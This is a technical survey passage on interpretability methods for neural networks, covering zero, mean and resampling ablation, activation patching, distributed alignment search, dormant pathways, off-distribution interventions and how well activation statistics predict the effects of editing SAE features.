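Miller and colleagues re-examined the best-known circuit, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small for the task with the two names. Its published score was 87%, meaning that it preserved that share of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. That score came from replacing whole components with their means at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of components, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower when they used resampling instead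 of the mean, and when they ablated at every token position instead of particular ones. Scores were substantially higher when they calculated one for each prompt before averaging.

A tiny transformer that computes a known program shows why no single score is the right one. The program outputs, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection in the network carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary under resampling, which replaces this information with an identical copy, but is essential under zero ablation, which destroys the information. An earlier study had counted the connection as part of the true circuit and found that three search algorithms, all based on resampling, failed to recover that circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that is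 needed under resampling as the standard, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, while mean ablation tests for one that picks the right name when the next word should be a name. Counterfactual inputs also partly define the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that replacing one of the names with a random name changes the task to choosing the right name over a random one.

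Later results show the same pattern. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), removing a set of components had nearly the same effect whether the replacements were zeros, means or resampled values, with results differing by at most seven points. But keeping only those components and replacing everything else preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that several methods for ranking components did well when the test inserted counterfactual values but much worse when it inserted zeros.

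### When zero and mean ablation disagree

In many experiments, the choice between zero and the mean makes little difference. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated circuits in five language models both ways. The accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of whole components and 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits made of single neurons. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five attention heads (the parallel units in an attention step) lowered a model's score on school mathematics problems by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means.

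*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares replacing units' activations with zero and replacing them with their means. In five models, the correlation between the two methods' results was at least 0.988. The mean activations in these models were close to zero, so both methods inserted nearly the same value, which likely explains the similar results. In GPT-2, where the means are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

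In an experiment on the language model Gemma-2-2B, zero ablation and mean ablation gave very different results for one SAE feature. The feature was active when a token appeared for the second time in random sequences of the form A B … A. To find out which attention head in the same layer produced this activity, the experimenter ablated the heads one at a time. Zeroing head 3 lowered the feature's code by 57%, compared with 19% for head 0 and 12% for head 6, so head 3 looked like the source. But mean-ablating head 3 raised the code by 7%. The largest change under mean ablation was a 14% rise from ablating head 2, which had no effect under zero ablation. The two methods agreed on another feature, whose code fell by about 30% when head 6 was ablated with either one.

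The means came from the same test sequences, all of which contained a repeated token, so any signal that head 3 adds in response to every repetition could survive in its mean. The result for head 3 may therefore not be an artefact of zeroing, even though a head hardly ever outputs exactly zero. The two results are compatible with a head whose average output supports the feature but whose variation between sequences does not. Inserting the head's output from matched sequences without a repetition would test more directly whether the head passes on information that a token has been repeated. Since this is one feature in one layer of one model, it shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how often.

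### Is any value privileged?

The effect of replacing a component's output with zero can depend on an arbitrary choice of offset. Suppose the component in the first example outputs 2 and 0 instead of 12 and 10, and the next layer computes max(0, h + 1). The next layer's output is the same as before for every input, either 3 or 1. But zeroing the component on an input with the concept now changes that output by −2 instead of −3. The results for the other four methods stay the same, because their replacement values shift by the same amount as the component's output.

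SAEs raise the same problem. One SAE could give a feature codes of 12 and 10 on two inputs, while another gives it codes of 2 and 0 and includes the constant 10d_k in its offset b. Both produce the same reconstructions, but on the first input, zeroing the feature subtracts 12d_k from the state with the first SAE and 2d_k with the second. A penalty on the size of the codes favours the second SAE. Zero is easier to justify as a replacement for a feature whose code is zero on most inputs than for an attention head, because it is the value the feature usually takes when the concept is absent. This justification doesn't apply to a feature that is active on nearly all inputs.

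The main argument for using values from other inputs is that the network actually produces them, which Mueller and colleagues give as a reason to prefer them to noise and constants. The later layers learned to handle such values, whereas an unusual constant might affect the output through a route that is inactive on ordinary inputs. If the two inputs differ only in the concept, a counterfactual value is also easy to interpret, because it is the component's value when the concept is absent.

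A patch can use a natural value and still create an unnatural state, because it combines one component from x_cf with everything else from x, and the network may never produce that combination. Li and Janson observe that the other neurons in a layer usually almost determine a neuron's value, so nearly any edit to a single component creates a state outside the natural distribution. They also argue that naturalness is the wrong test, because an unnatural value does no harm if the later layers respond to it as they would to the original, and a natural value can still make them process x as a different input.

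*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) examines how mixing values from two runs changes the measured effect. Suppose a later unit multiplies a component's value by another quantity, and the product is 12 × 3 on x and 10 × 1 on x_cf. Patching 10 into the run on x lowers the output from 36 to 30, a change of 6. Patching 12 into the run on x_cf raises it from 10 to 12, a change of 2. The difference of 4 is an interaction between the component and the rest of the state, so neither effect is due to the component alone, even though both inserted values are natural.

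The interaction tends to shrink as the two inputs become more alike. For sentences that differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the two directions of patching ranked attention heads almost identically (correlation 0.996). On the task with two names, the correlation was 0.919 when the counterfactual swapped the names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15.

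No single replacement value suits every purpose. For a claim that a network responds to the presence of a concept, the most suitable replacement is the feature's value on a closely matched input without the concept. Patching values in both directions between the two inputs shows how far the result depends on the rest of the network's state. If no close match exists, as when the only counterpart to a photograph of a face is the same face without eyes, a mean or an optimised constant can still show whether the feature's variation matters over a stated set of inputs. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave the replacement value, the reference set and the output measure implicit. Readers need all three to know what an ablation tested.

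## Effects created by the edit rather than by the network

Even a natural replacement value can change the output through a route the network does not normally use. This happens when an edit links two normally separate parts of the network's state, one that varies with the concept but affects nothing and one that affects the output but never varies. The output then changes as it would if the concept had changed, so the experiment seems to have found where the network represents the concept.

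### A dormant pathway in two coordinates

Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first, h₁, is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer depends on it. The output equals the second, h₂, which is 0 on every ordinary input, so the concept has no influence on the output. The route from h₂ to the output is a dormant pathway.

Activation patching can copy just the part of a state that lies along one direction. If h_b is the state in the run that the researcher edits, h_s is the state from the other input and d is a unit vector, the edited state is

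h′ = h_b + (d · (h_s − h_b)) d

When we patch from h₁ = 1 into h₁ = −1, h_s = (1, 0) and h_b = (−1, 0), so h_s − h_b = (2, 0).

| What the patch copies | Edited state | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| The part along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | +1 |
| The part along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |

The first patch moves the state along (1, 1)/√2 by an amount determined by the difference in h₁, which also changes h₂. A patch along h₁ alone would not affect the output, and neither would a patch along h₂ alone, because h₂ is 0 for both inputs. Copying the rest of the state, along (1, −1)/√2, has an equal and opposite effect, so copying the whole state leaves the output at 0.

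### Distributed alignment search

Few researchers would choose the direction (1, 1)/√2 by hand, but a method that searches for directions with large effects may well find it. The best-known such method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. DAS searches over directions because a concept may lie along one that no single neuron matches.

1. State a hypothesis about a variable that the network might compute, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence. For each pair of inputs, work out what the output should be if this variable took its value from the other input.
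2. Start with a random direction at a chosen layer and patch along it.
3. Adjust the direction by gradient descent to make the expected output more probable, leaving the network's weights fixed. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p(expected output).
4. Patch new pairs and count how often the expected output appears. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

DAS can also learn several directions at once, and a variant called Boundless DAS learns how many to use. In each case, the loss depends on the output of the patched run, not on how the patch changed that output.

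*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) introduced the dormant-pathway argument and showed that DAS can find such directions in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between two names. In the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had found for this task, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and heads in later layers use it to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, but they found no significant contribution from it.

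Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction on the hidden activations of this MLP and another on the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much this reduced the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the log-odds on average favored the wrong name after the patch.

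| What the patch copies | Reduction in preference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

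The disconnected part of the MLP direction is its component in the nullspace of the MLP's output matrix. This matrix maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 output coordinates, so its nullspace has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes within it have no effect on anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed this component from the DAS direction, most of the direction's effect disappeared, even though patching along the component alone had no effect. The residual stream has no such nullspace, so there they instead used the directions that the name-copying heads cannot pick up.

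The test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting does not explain the result. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction in its hidden activations, with an even larger effect. Because the method also works on random weights, its success does not show that training gave the MLP a role in the task.

The same thing happened with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along a single direction in an MLP could make the model output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of that direction, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

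### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these effects as facts about distributed representations, and think well-documented cases would be evidence of "latent causal structure".

Wu and colleagues' main technical objection concerns a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used to explain illusory directions. The network turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and computes the output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. It uses h₃, so (0, 0, 1) should count as a faithful direction. But this direction also has a component in the nullspace, which the test for illusory directions removes. When Wu and colleagues removed it, only 20% of the patch's effect remained, so the test wrongly rejected a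 faithful direction. For example, patching from x′ = 5 into x = 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5.

This 20% depends on not rescaling the patched vector. Removing the nullspace component leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than a unit vector, and Wu and colleagues patched with it at that length. They expected that rescaling it to unit length would make the loss larger, but the rescaled vector gives an output of 5 again, so the faithful direction passes the nullspace test. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which joins the disconnected h₁ to the dormant h₂, also passes with rescaling. The toy network's output depends on only one direction of the state, so every direction that has any effect leaves the same vector once its nullspace component is removed and the remainder is rescaled. Without rescaling, the bad direction keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than the faithful one keeps. Wu and colleagues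 are therefore right that the test can't separate the two directions here, though not quite for the reason they gave.

They also questioned the evidence from GPT-2, arguing that a patch that changes 4.2% of predictions is a failure to find any relevant structure. A reduction in log-odds can look large even when the output has barely changed. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference for that name but leaves the prediction the same. Their own DAS runs agreed with the original figures, with an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. In the experiments on facts, each direction had been trained and tested on a single pair, so DAS only had to learn to return one particular answer.

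The last criticism is fair and considerably weakens the results on facts. The criticism of the 46.7% seems weaker, because several components usually contribute to a signal in this circuit, and Makelov and colleagues point out that three contributions of this size would change the prediction. More importantly, there is evidence besides the nullspace test. Copying the whole MLP activation, which transfers everything the MLP computes about the order of the names, slightly *increased* the preference for the right name.

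That result still allows another interpretation, which Makelov and colleagues discuss. Two subspaces of the MLP could both carry the position of the name but have opposite effects that cancel. Mathematically, this is the same as a disconnected direction paired with a dormant one. They consider it unlikely because the random MLP also contained such a direction, and almost any MLP between two communicating components should contain one. It would be strange if all of those MLPs took part in the task and their effects cancelled. This argument does not rule out cancellation in a particular layer. Under either interpretation, though, the unmodified MLP does not pass on the position of the name, because its net contribution is close to zero.

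### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

In the GPT-2 results table, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful has a larger effect than the whole residual stream. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen and measures how common it is.

Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the full difference between the two states, and let w be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the state, taken halfway between them. For a small change v, the output moves by about w · v. A patch along d adds (d · Δ)d to the state, so its effect is

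e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

Whole-state patching adds Δ, and its effect is w · Δ. For any set of perpendicular unit vectors d that spans the state space, the effects e(d) add up to exactly w · Δ. The effect along one direction can therefore exceed the whole-state effect only if the effects along the other directions add up to a negative number, as in the two-coordinate example, where +1 and −1 add up to 0. The equation is a first-order approximation, so it ignores the curvature of the later layers.

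The largest effect that any single direction can have on one pair is

½(w · Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

The direction that reaches it lies halfway between w and Δ. In the two-coordinate example, w = (0, 1) and Δ = (2, 0), so the maximum is 1 and the best direction is (1, 1)/√2. A fully dormant pathway is thus the extreme case, in which w and Δ are perpendicular. The same thing happens to a lesser degree at other angles. With w = (1, 1) and Δ = (1, 0), copying the whole state has an effect of 1, while the halfway direction has an effect of 1.207. If θ is the angle between w and Δ and is below 90°, the largest effect as a multiple of the whole-state effect is

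½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The effect of a learned direction within this range depends on its training objective. With cross-entropy, the loss keeps falling as the effect grows until the expected output is almost certain, so training pushes the direction towards the halfway point. Other objectives are lowest at a chosen effect, such as one that penalises the squared distance from the effect of replacing the whole input. A third kind is fitted only to the network's states, without using its output, as when a researcher takes the difference between the mean states of two classes.

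Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen language models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They began with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, an effect they call T. When they trained DAS with a cross-entropy loss, its effect exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect ranged from 1.64 T to 3.00 T across models. When they instead trained it to match T with a squared-error loss, its effect differed from T by a median of 3.0%. The network, data and starting directions were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the objective.

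The excess is so large because the angle between w and Δ is typically wide. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, for which the formula gives a maximum effect of about 3.3 T. But when the names in the two-name task came from a list of twenty, even the best single direction had an effect below T in every model.

If the two inputs also differed in a second feature that pushed the output the other way, copying the whole state would include that opposing effect. A direction that isolated the target concept would then correctly have a larger effect than copying the whole state. To test this explanation, Tanyel and Ayvaz used sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of model and task.

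### Inside the network

In earlier layers, whole-state patching at one token usually has a smaller effect than T, because the output also depends on other tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this effect at each of 18,221 combinations of task, layer and sentence region in six small models. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other region of the sentence. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

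Much of the excess comes from changes in attention. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B received a positive movie review and a patch from a negative one, or the reverse. At the verb ("cherished") in layer 10, whole-state patching had an effect of about 0.1 T and DAS had an effect of 0.86 T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run, the effect of DAS fell to 0.09 T. Patching along the learned direction had made the last token attend more strongly to the verb, which copying the verb's whole state did not do. Across the places they tested, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the summed excess but kept 90% of the summed effect of whole-state patching.

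Aiming at T does not solve the problem inside the network, because a single token does not normally produce all of T. Training with a squared error aimed at T still gave a larger effect than whole-state patching, while aiming at the whole-state effect measured at that place gave an effect close to it. The difference between class means, which needs no training, also came close to the whole-state effect. But when Tanyel and Ayvaz used the direction halfway between that difference and the average gradient, they got 2.11 times the whole-state effect, again without training. So the inflation comes from the direction, and training for effect reliably finds a direction that produces it.

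On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in language models, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that nearly all of this lead comes from DAS producing larger effects than copying the entire state does at the same places, so the lead alone is not evidence that DAS locates concepts better.

Whole-state patching is a good reference because it involves no training and copies everything the network computed at that place. But it measures only the size of an effect, so it can miss a bad direction. In the toy network with the state (x, 0, x), the bad direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as the whole state. A direction can also be right even if its effect is too large. The residual-stream direction of Makelov and colleagues has independent support because it is similar to the direction that most affects the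 name-copying heads (cosine 0.78), and the earlier heads in the circuit write to it. It probably does carry the position of the name, but 140.7% probably overstates what the network does with it.

### States the network never produces

A dormant pathway is one example of a wider problem, in which an edit creates a state outside the natural distribution. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching makes such states hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

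√(r² + r²) = r√2

If a network's natural states fill a disc, taking one coordinate from one state and the other coordinate from another can give a point outside the disc, even though both coordinates have natural values. In any number of dimensions, the only convex shape that prevents this is a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. For a ball, an ellipsoid or a tilted box, some combination of two natural states falls outside.

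Grant and colleagues measured how far interventions in language models moved states from natural ones. They used the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to turn it into another set. They tested adding the difference between two class means, replacing states with an SAE's reconstructions, and patching with Boundless DAS. In all three cases, the edited states were farther from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other.

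Such a divergence does not have to matter. If it lies in the nullspace of the next weight matrix, the matrix gives the same output as before. It is also harmless if a later layer depends only on whether a value is positive or negative and the edit keeps the sign. Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs. One of their examples has three units and four coordinates:

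u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network chooses class A if the sum of the units is positive. Natural class A states are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates u₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates u₂. Natural class B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the units. Therefore, u₃ is always zero on natural inputs.

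The difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), is computed by averaging, without any training. Adding it to either class B state changes the answer to A. For (0, 0, 1, 1), the change comes from u₁, a unit that natural class A inputs also use. For (0, 0, 1, 0), it comes entirely through a hidden route, u₃. The output alone does not show which route produced the answer.

An off-distribution edit may also have no visible effect in the tested contexts but change the answer in others. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling it out completely would mean testing every context.

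Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A hidden pathway may be acceptable if a researcher only wants to change a model's behaviour, but it undermines a claim that the unmodified network produces the behaviour through the edited state.

### Keeping edits close to natural states

Grant and colleagues propose adding a term to the DAS loss that pulls each edited state towards natural ones. For each edit, they average natural states in which the variables already have the values that the edit should produce. If ĥ is the edited state and c is this average, the extra term is

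½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, c)

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding the counterfactual latent loss to Boundless DAS with a small weight reduced the divergence between edited activations and those the network normally produces, without lowering accuracy. Another version of the loss applies only to the learned causal directions. In a small network trained on artificial data, using this version in place of the ordinary DAS loss reduced the Earth Mover's Distance along those directions from 0.032 to 0.007, with an accuracy of 0.9988 compared with 0.997 for the ordinary loss. The learned directions also transferred better to classes outside their training set.

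These results are evidence that the loss makes edits more natural and more general. They do not show that it prevents hidden pathways, and Grant and colleagues say it only lowers the risk. The loss penalises both harmless and pernicious divergence.

A more direct test needs models in which the false successes are known. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such models by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained language models. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before, and switching the pathways off shows which interventions depended on them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found the pathways easily. In a task of choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on an added pathway when that pathway could push individual units outside their natural range.

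In the same task, two common measures of the edited layer's distance from natural states did worse than chance at identifying false successes in every model, because the false successes were often closer to natural states than the genuine ones. This is a problem for any remedy that only keeps the edited state natural. Liu and Chen got better results by restricting units further along the network to their range on natural inputs that lead to the same output, then measuring how much of the effect disappeared. The test worked well when a hidden pathway pushed individual units out of range, but it was unreliable when each unit stayed in range and only their combination was unusual. In GPT-2, nearly all DAS successes ran mainly through added pathways, but a training penalty on unnatural activity in later layers reduced that share to under 5%.

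The planted pathways show that DAS will use a convenient hidden route if one exists, but not how often ordinary models contain one. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range units. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes in a subject-verb agreement task did when Liu and Chen kept DAS away from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The low figures are compatible with the widespread inflation that Tanyel and Ayvaz found, because an inflated direction need not push any unit out of its range. Liu and Chen's test also restricts MLP units, while much of the inflation inside the network runs through attention.

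### What reaches plain feature ablation

Ablating one SAE feature avoids part of the problem with DAS, because an ordinary SAE's training objective does not include the network's output. Training therefore does not push the SAE's directions towards the halfway point between w and Δ. Even when combining several features from one SAE to imitate a feature from another, Li fitted them to that feature's contribution to the state rather than to its effect.

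The inflation that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured therefore does not carry over directly to ablating or steering SAE features. They tested only patches between inputs, and their sum rule requires perpendicular parts, whereas SAE features overlap. Selection can still be a problem if a researcher measures every feature in a large dictionary and reports the one with the largest effect. Testing that feature on new inputs would not remove the problem if its direction has an inflated effect on those inputs too.

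Ablation can also activate dormant pathways, because subtracting along a direction moves the state just as patching does. In the two-coordinate example, removing the part of (−1, 0) that lies along (1, 1)/√2 leaves (−0.5, 0.5), and the output changes by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues found something similar with an edit of the form x − (v · x)v, which sets a projection to zero when v has unit length. They chose v to imitate an established method for editing facts in GPT-2 XL, and did not fix its length. The edit could replace a fact as that method does, but it stopped working almost entirely when they removed the part of v in the nullspace. Because v was fitted to produce an effect, the result shows that ablation-like edits can act through dormant pathways, but not that ordinary SAE features have this flaw.

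An SAE is unlikely to learn (1, 1)/√2 in the example. Since h₂ is always 0, any feature that adds to h₂ makes the reconstruction worse, unless another active feature cancels it. But a small h₂ component adds little error. Suppose the state is (1, 0), the decoder direction is (0.995, 0.1) and the code is 0.995. The squared reconstruction error is then only 1% of the state's squared length. If the output is 10h₂, ablating the feature changes the output by about −1, although h₂ never varies on ordinary inputs. SAE training would tend to shrink this component, whereas effect-seeking training would enlarge it. None of these experiments measures how often trained SAEs have components like this.

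Unnatural combinations of values reach ablation in full, and they require neither a learned direction nor a second input. In another example from Grant and colleagues, a network decides by the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ equals h₂ on every natural input, so the two always cancel. For the state (3, 3, −1, −1), y is −1. Setting h₂ to zero makes y equal to 2 and reverses the decision, although on natural inputs the decision depends only on h₃ and h₄. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice. The example still shows how a clean ablation of a single variable can have a large effect that says little about what normally determines the output.

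Whole-state patching can also help to interpret an ablation, provided both edits use the same matched input without the concept, at the same layer and tokens. The ablation should set the feature's code to its value on that input, not to zero, and the patch should replace the whole state with the state from that input. If changing the feature has a clear effect on the output but replacing the whole state has none, the network's own states at that place do not transmit the difference to the output on those inputs. The feature's effect then depends on separating it from the rest of the state, which the network itself does not do.

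## Why activation statistics do not predict the effect of removal

Researchers usually use correlation to choose which feature to remove from a dictionary of thousands or millions. They run the network on ordinary inputs, record the codes, and keep the features whose activity best tracks the behaviour they want to explain. The statistic can be a correlation coefficient, the difference between a feature's mean codes on two classes of input, or the feature's weight in a linear probe. All of these statistics describe the unedited network, and they predict the effect of an edit poorly.

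### A perfect predictor with no effect

As in the earlier example of a face feature and the output "person", the input can affect both a feature and the output:

feature ← input → output

A feature can predict the output better than any feature the output depends on, even when removing it would not change the output. Suppose z₁ and z₂, the activations of features 1 and 2, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and z₃, the activation of feature 3, is always their sum. The later layers compute the output z₁ + z₂ from features 1 and 2 and never use feature 3. Removing feature 3 therefore leaves the output unchanged, although z₃ predicts the output exactly and neither z₁ nor z₂ does so alone.

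| Feature | Correlation with the output | Average change when set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.71 | −0.5 |
| z₂ | 0.71 | −0.5 |
| z₃ | 1.00 | 0 |

Collecting more data would not help, because the correlation of 1 is real. Ablating z₃ would show that z₃ has no effect, but a researcher who ablates only the top-ranked feature will never test z₁ or z₂.

### Attribution as edit times gradient

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compare such statistics with the quantity that matters to someone planning an edit. Let h be the network's state at all the tokens the edit can change, F(h) the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(h) the edit. For zero ablation of feature k, Δ(h) is −z_k d_k at each token. The intervention attribution of the edit is

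α = E[Δ(h) · ∇F(h)]

On each prompt, the dot product of the edit and the gradient ∇F(h) estimates how much the output will change, as w · v did for patching. E averages these estimates over prompts. For example, if a feature's code is 2 and the output rises by 0.3 per unit along d_k, the estimated change from ablating the feature is −0.6.

One backward pass, the computation that training uses to find gradients, gives the gradient for a prompt, and that gradient can be used for every feature in the dictionary. Marks and colleagues used this approximation, known as attribution patching, to search for circuits. In the formula, a feature's activity determines the size of the edit, but the effect depends just as much on the gradient, which activation statistics don't measure.

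### What recordings leave open

Suppose a researcher has recorded two states (h₁, h₂), (1, 0) and (3, 0), with outputs 1 and 3. The output could be h₁, h₁ + 5h₂ or h₁ − 5h₂, because h₂ is 0 in both recordings. Every statistic of the recordings is the same in all three cases, but adding 1 to h₂ changes the output by 0, 5 or −5 respectively.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version. Take any two recorded states x₁ and x₂, and a unit vector v perpendicular to the difference between them. For any number t, the function

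F_t(x) = F(x) + t v · (x − x₁)

has the same values as F on both states. But the attribution of an edit that adds εv is larger under F_t than under F by εt. Since t can be any number, the recordings are compatible with any attribution at all. With more prompts, let V be the space that the differences between recorded states span. If the average edit has any component outside V, no statistic of the recordings determines the size or even the sign of its attribution, unless the researcher has other grounds for ruling out some of the possible functions. The dormant pathway from the previous section is an example, since its coordinate never varies on ordinary inputs.

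In their experiments, Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, so V had at most ten dimensions, while the states had hundreds or thousands of coordinates per token. For the median feature, over 99.9% of the length of a steering edit lay outside V. A large and varied set of prompts would enlarge V and might remove this obstacle. The theorem limits only what activation statistics can establish, so a researcher who has the network's weights can still compute the gradient.

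### Three reasons for the gap

Correlations can mislead even when the recordings cover the direction of the edit. One way to turn a correlation into a prediction is to fit a straight line to the output against the feature's score, d_k · h at the last token, and multiply the slope by the average change that the edit makes to the score. Guo and colleagues call the result the probe-implied change, ρ, and prove that it differs from the attribution by exactly three terms:

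ρ − α = s + c − e

- **Curvature (s).** The slope of a line through the recorded points can differ from the output's average slope at those points. Guo and colleagues call this term the Stein residual.
- **Omitted variables (c).** Other parts of the state vary together with the score. The fitted slope includes their influence on the output, but the edit does not move them.
- **Covariance of edit and sensitivity (e).** The edit may be larger on the prompts where the output is more sensitive to it.

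Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The last column of the table adds the exact average effect of making the whole edit.

| Term | State | Output | Edit | ρ | α | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | h is −1 or 1 | h³ | add 1 to h | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | h₁ and h₂ are always equal | h₂ | add 1 to h₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance | h is 0 or 2 | h²/4 | set h to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

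In the curvature example, the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) has slope 1, but h³ has slope 3 at both of those points. The omitted-variable example has the same structure as the diagram above, because h₁ predicts the output perfectly but does not affect it. A direction that mixes several correlated concepts is a separate problem.

If a feature's activation h is 0 on half of the inputs and 2 on the other half, ablating it changes h by 0 or −2, an average of −1. If the output's slope with respect to h is 0 when h is 0 and 1 when h is 2, multiplying the change by the slope for each input gives effects of 0 and −2, which also average −1. Multiplying the average change (−1) by the average slope (0.5) gives −0.5 instead. The difference is the covariance between the change and the slope. This covariance is zero when steering adds a fixed amount to h, but it matters when ablating sparse autoencoder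 (SAE) features, because most of them are active on few tokens and so the change varies a lot.

The last column complicates the comparison because, in the covariance example, the probe gives the exact effect of the ablation and the attribution gives twice that. The probe is exact because the recorded states happen to include h = 0, the value that the ablation inserts, so the fitted line connects the points at h = 2 and h = 0. The attribution extends the slope at h = 2 all the way to 0. This is a first-order estimate, which can be inaccurate when removing a feature changes the state by a large amount.

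Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, address this error for activation patching. If δ is the edit on one prompt and Q is the matrix of the output's second derivatives, they add a correction:

∇F · δ + ½ δ · Qδ

When h is 2 in the covariance example, the first-order estimate is −2 and the correction is +1, so their sum is −1, the exact change. The ratio of the correction to the estimate, 0.5 here, indicates how unreliable the estimate may be. When the ratio is near 1, even the estimate's sign may be wrong. Zhang and Wang recommend screening every component with the plain gradient and correcting only those with a high ratio, because the correction takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass. The correction needs the curvature of the whole later network. When they used only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, the error exceeded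 750%, worse than with no correction.

### Four language models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, finding antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They picked features from recorded activations using FDFI, a statistical measure of feature importance that allows for dependence between features. They fitted probes only within groups of prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length, since a probe fitted across groups mostly picks up differences between answers and lengths.

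For steering by a fixed amount, the median attribution of the selected features was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's slope, depending on the model. Noise in the slopes does not explain this gap. Guo and colleagues simulated noisy slopes whose true values equalled the attributions, and none of 20,000 simulated medians was as low as the observed one in any model.

The attribution was also much closer than the probe slope to the measured effects of editing the network. When they steered 380 features with large probe slopes by a small amount, the attribution had the right sign and was closer to the measured effect than the slope in every case. When they increased the step to the feature's highest recorded activation, the sign was still right in at least 93% of cases. At five times that step, the approximation failed for many features, and between 39% and 74% of the measured effects differed from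 the attribution by more than half the attribution's size.

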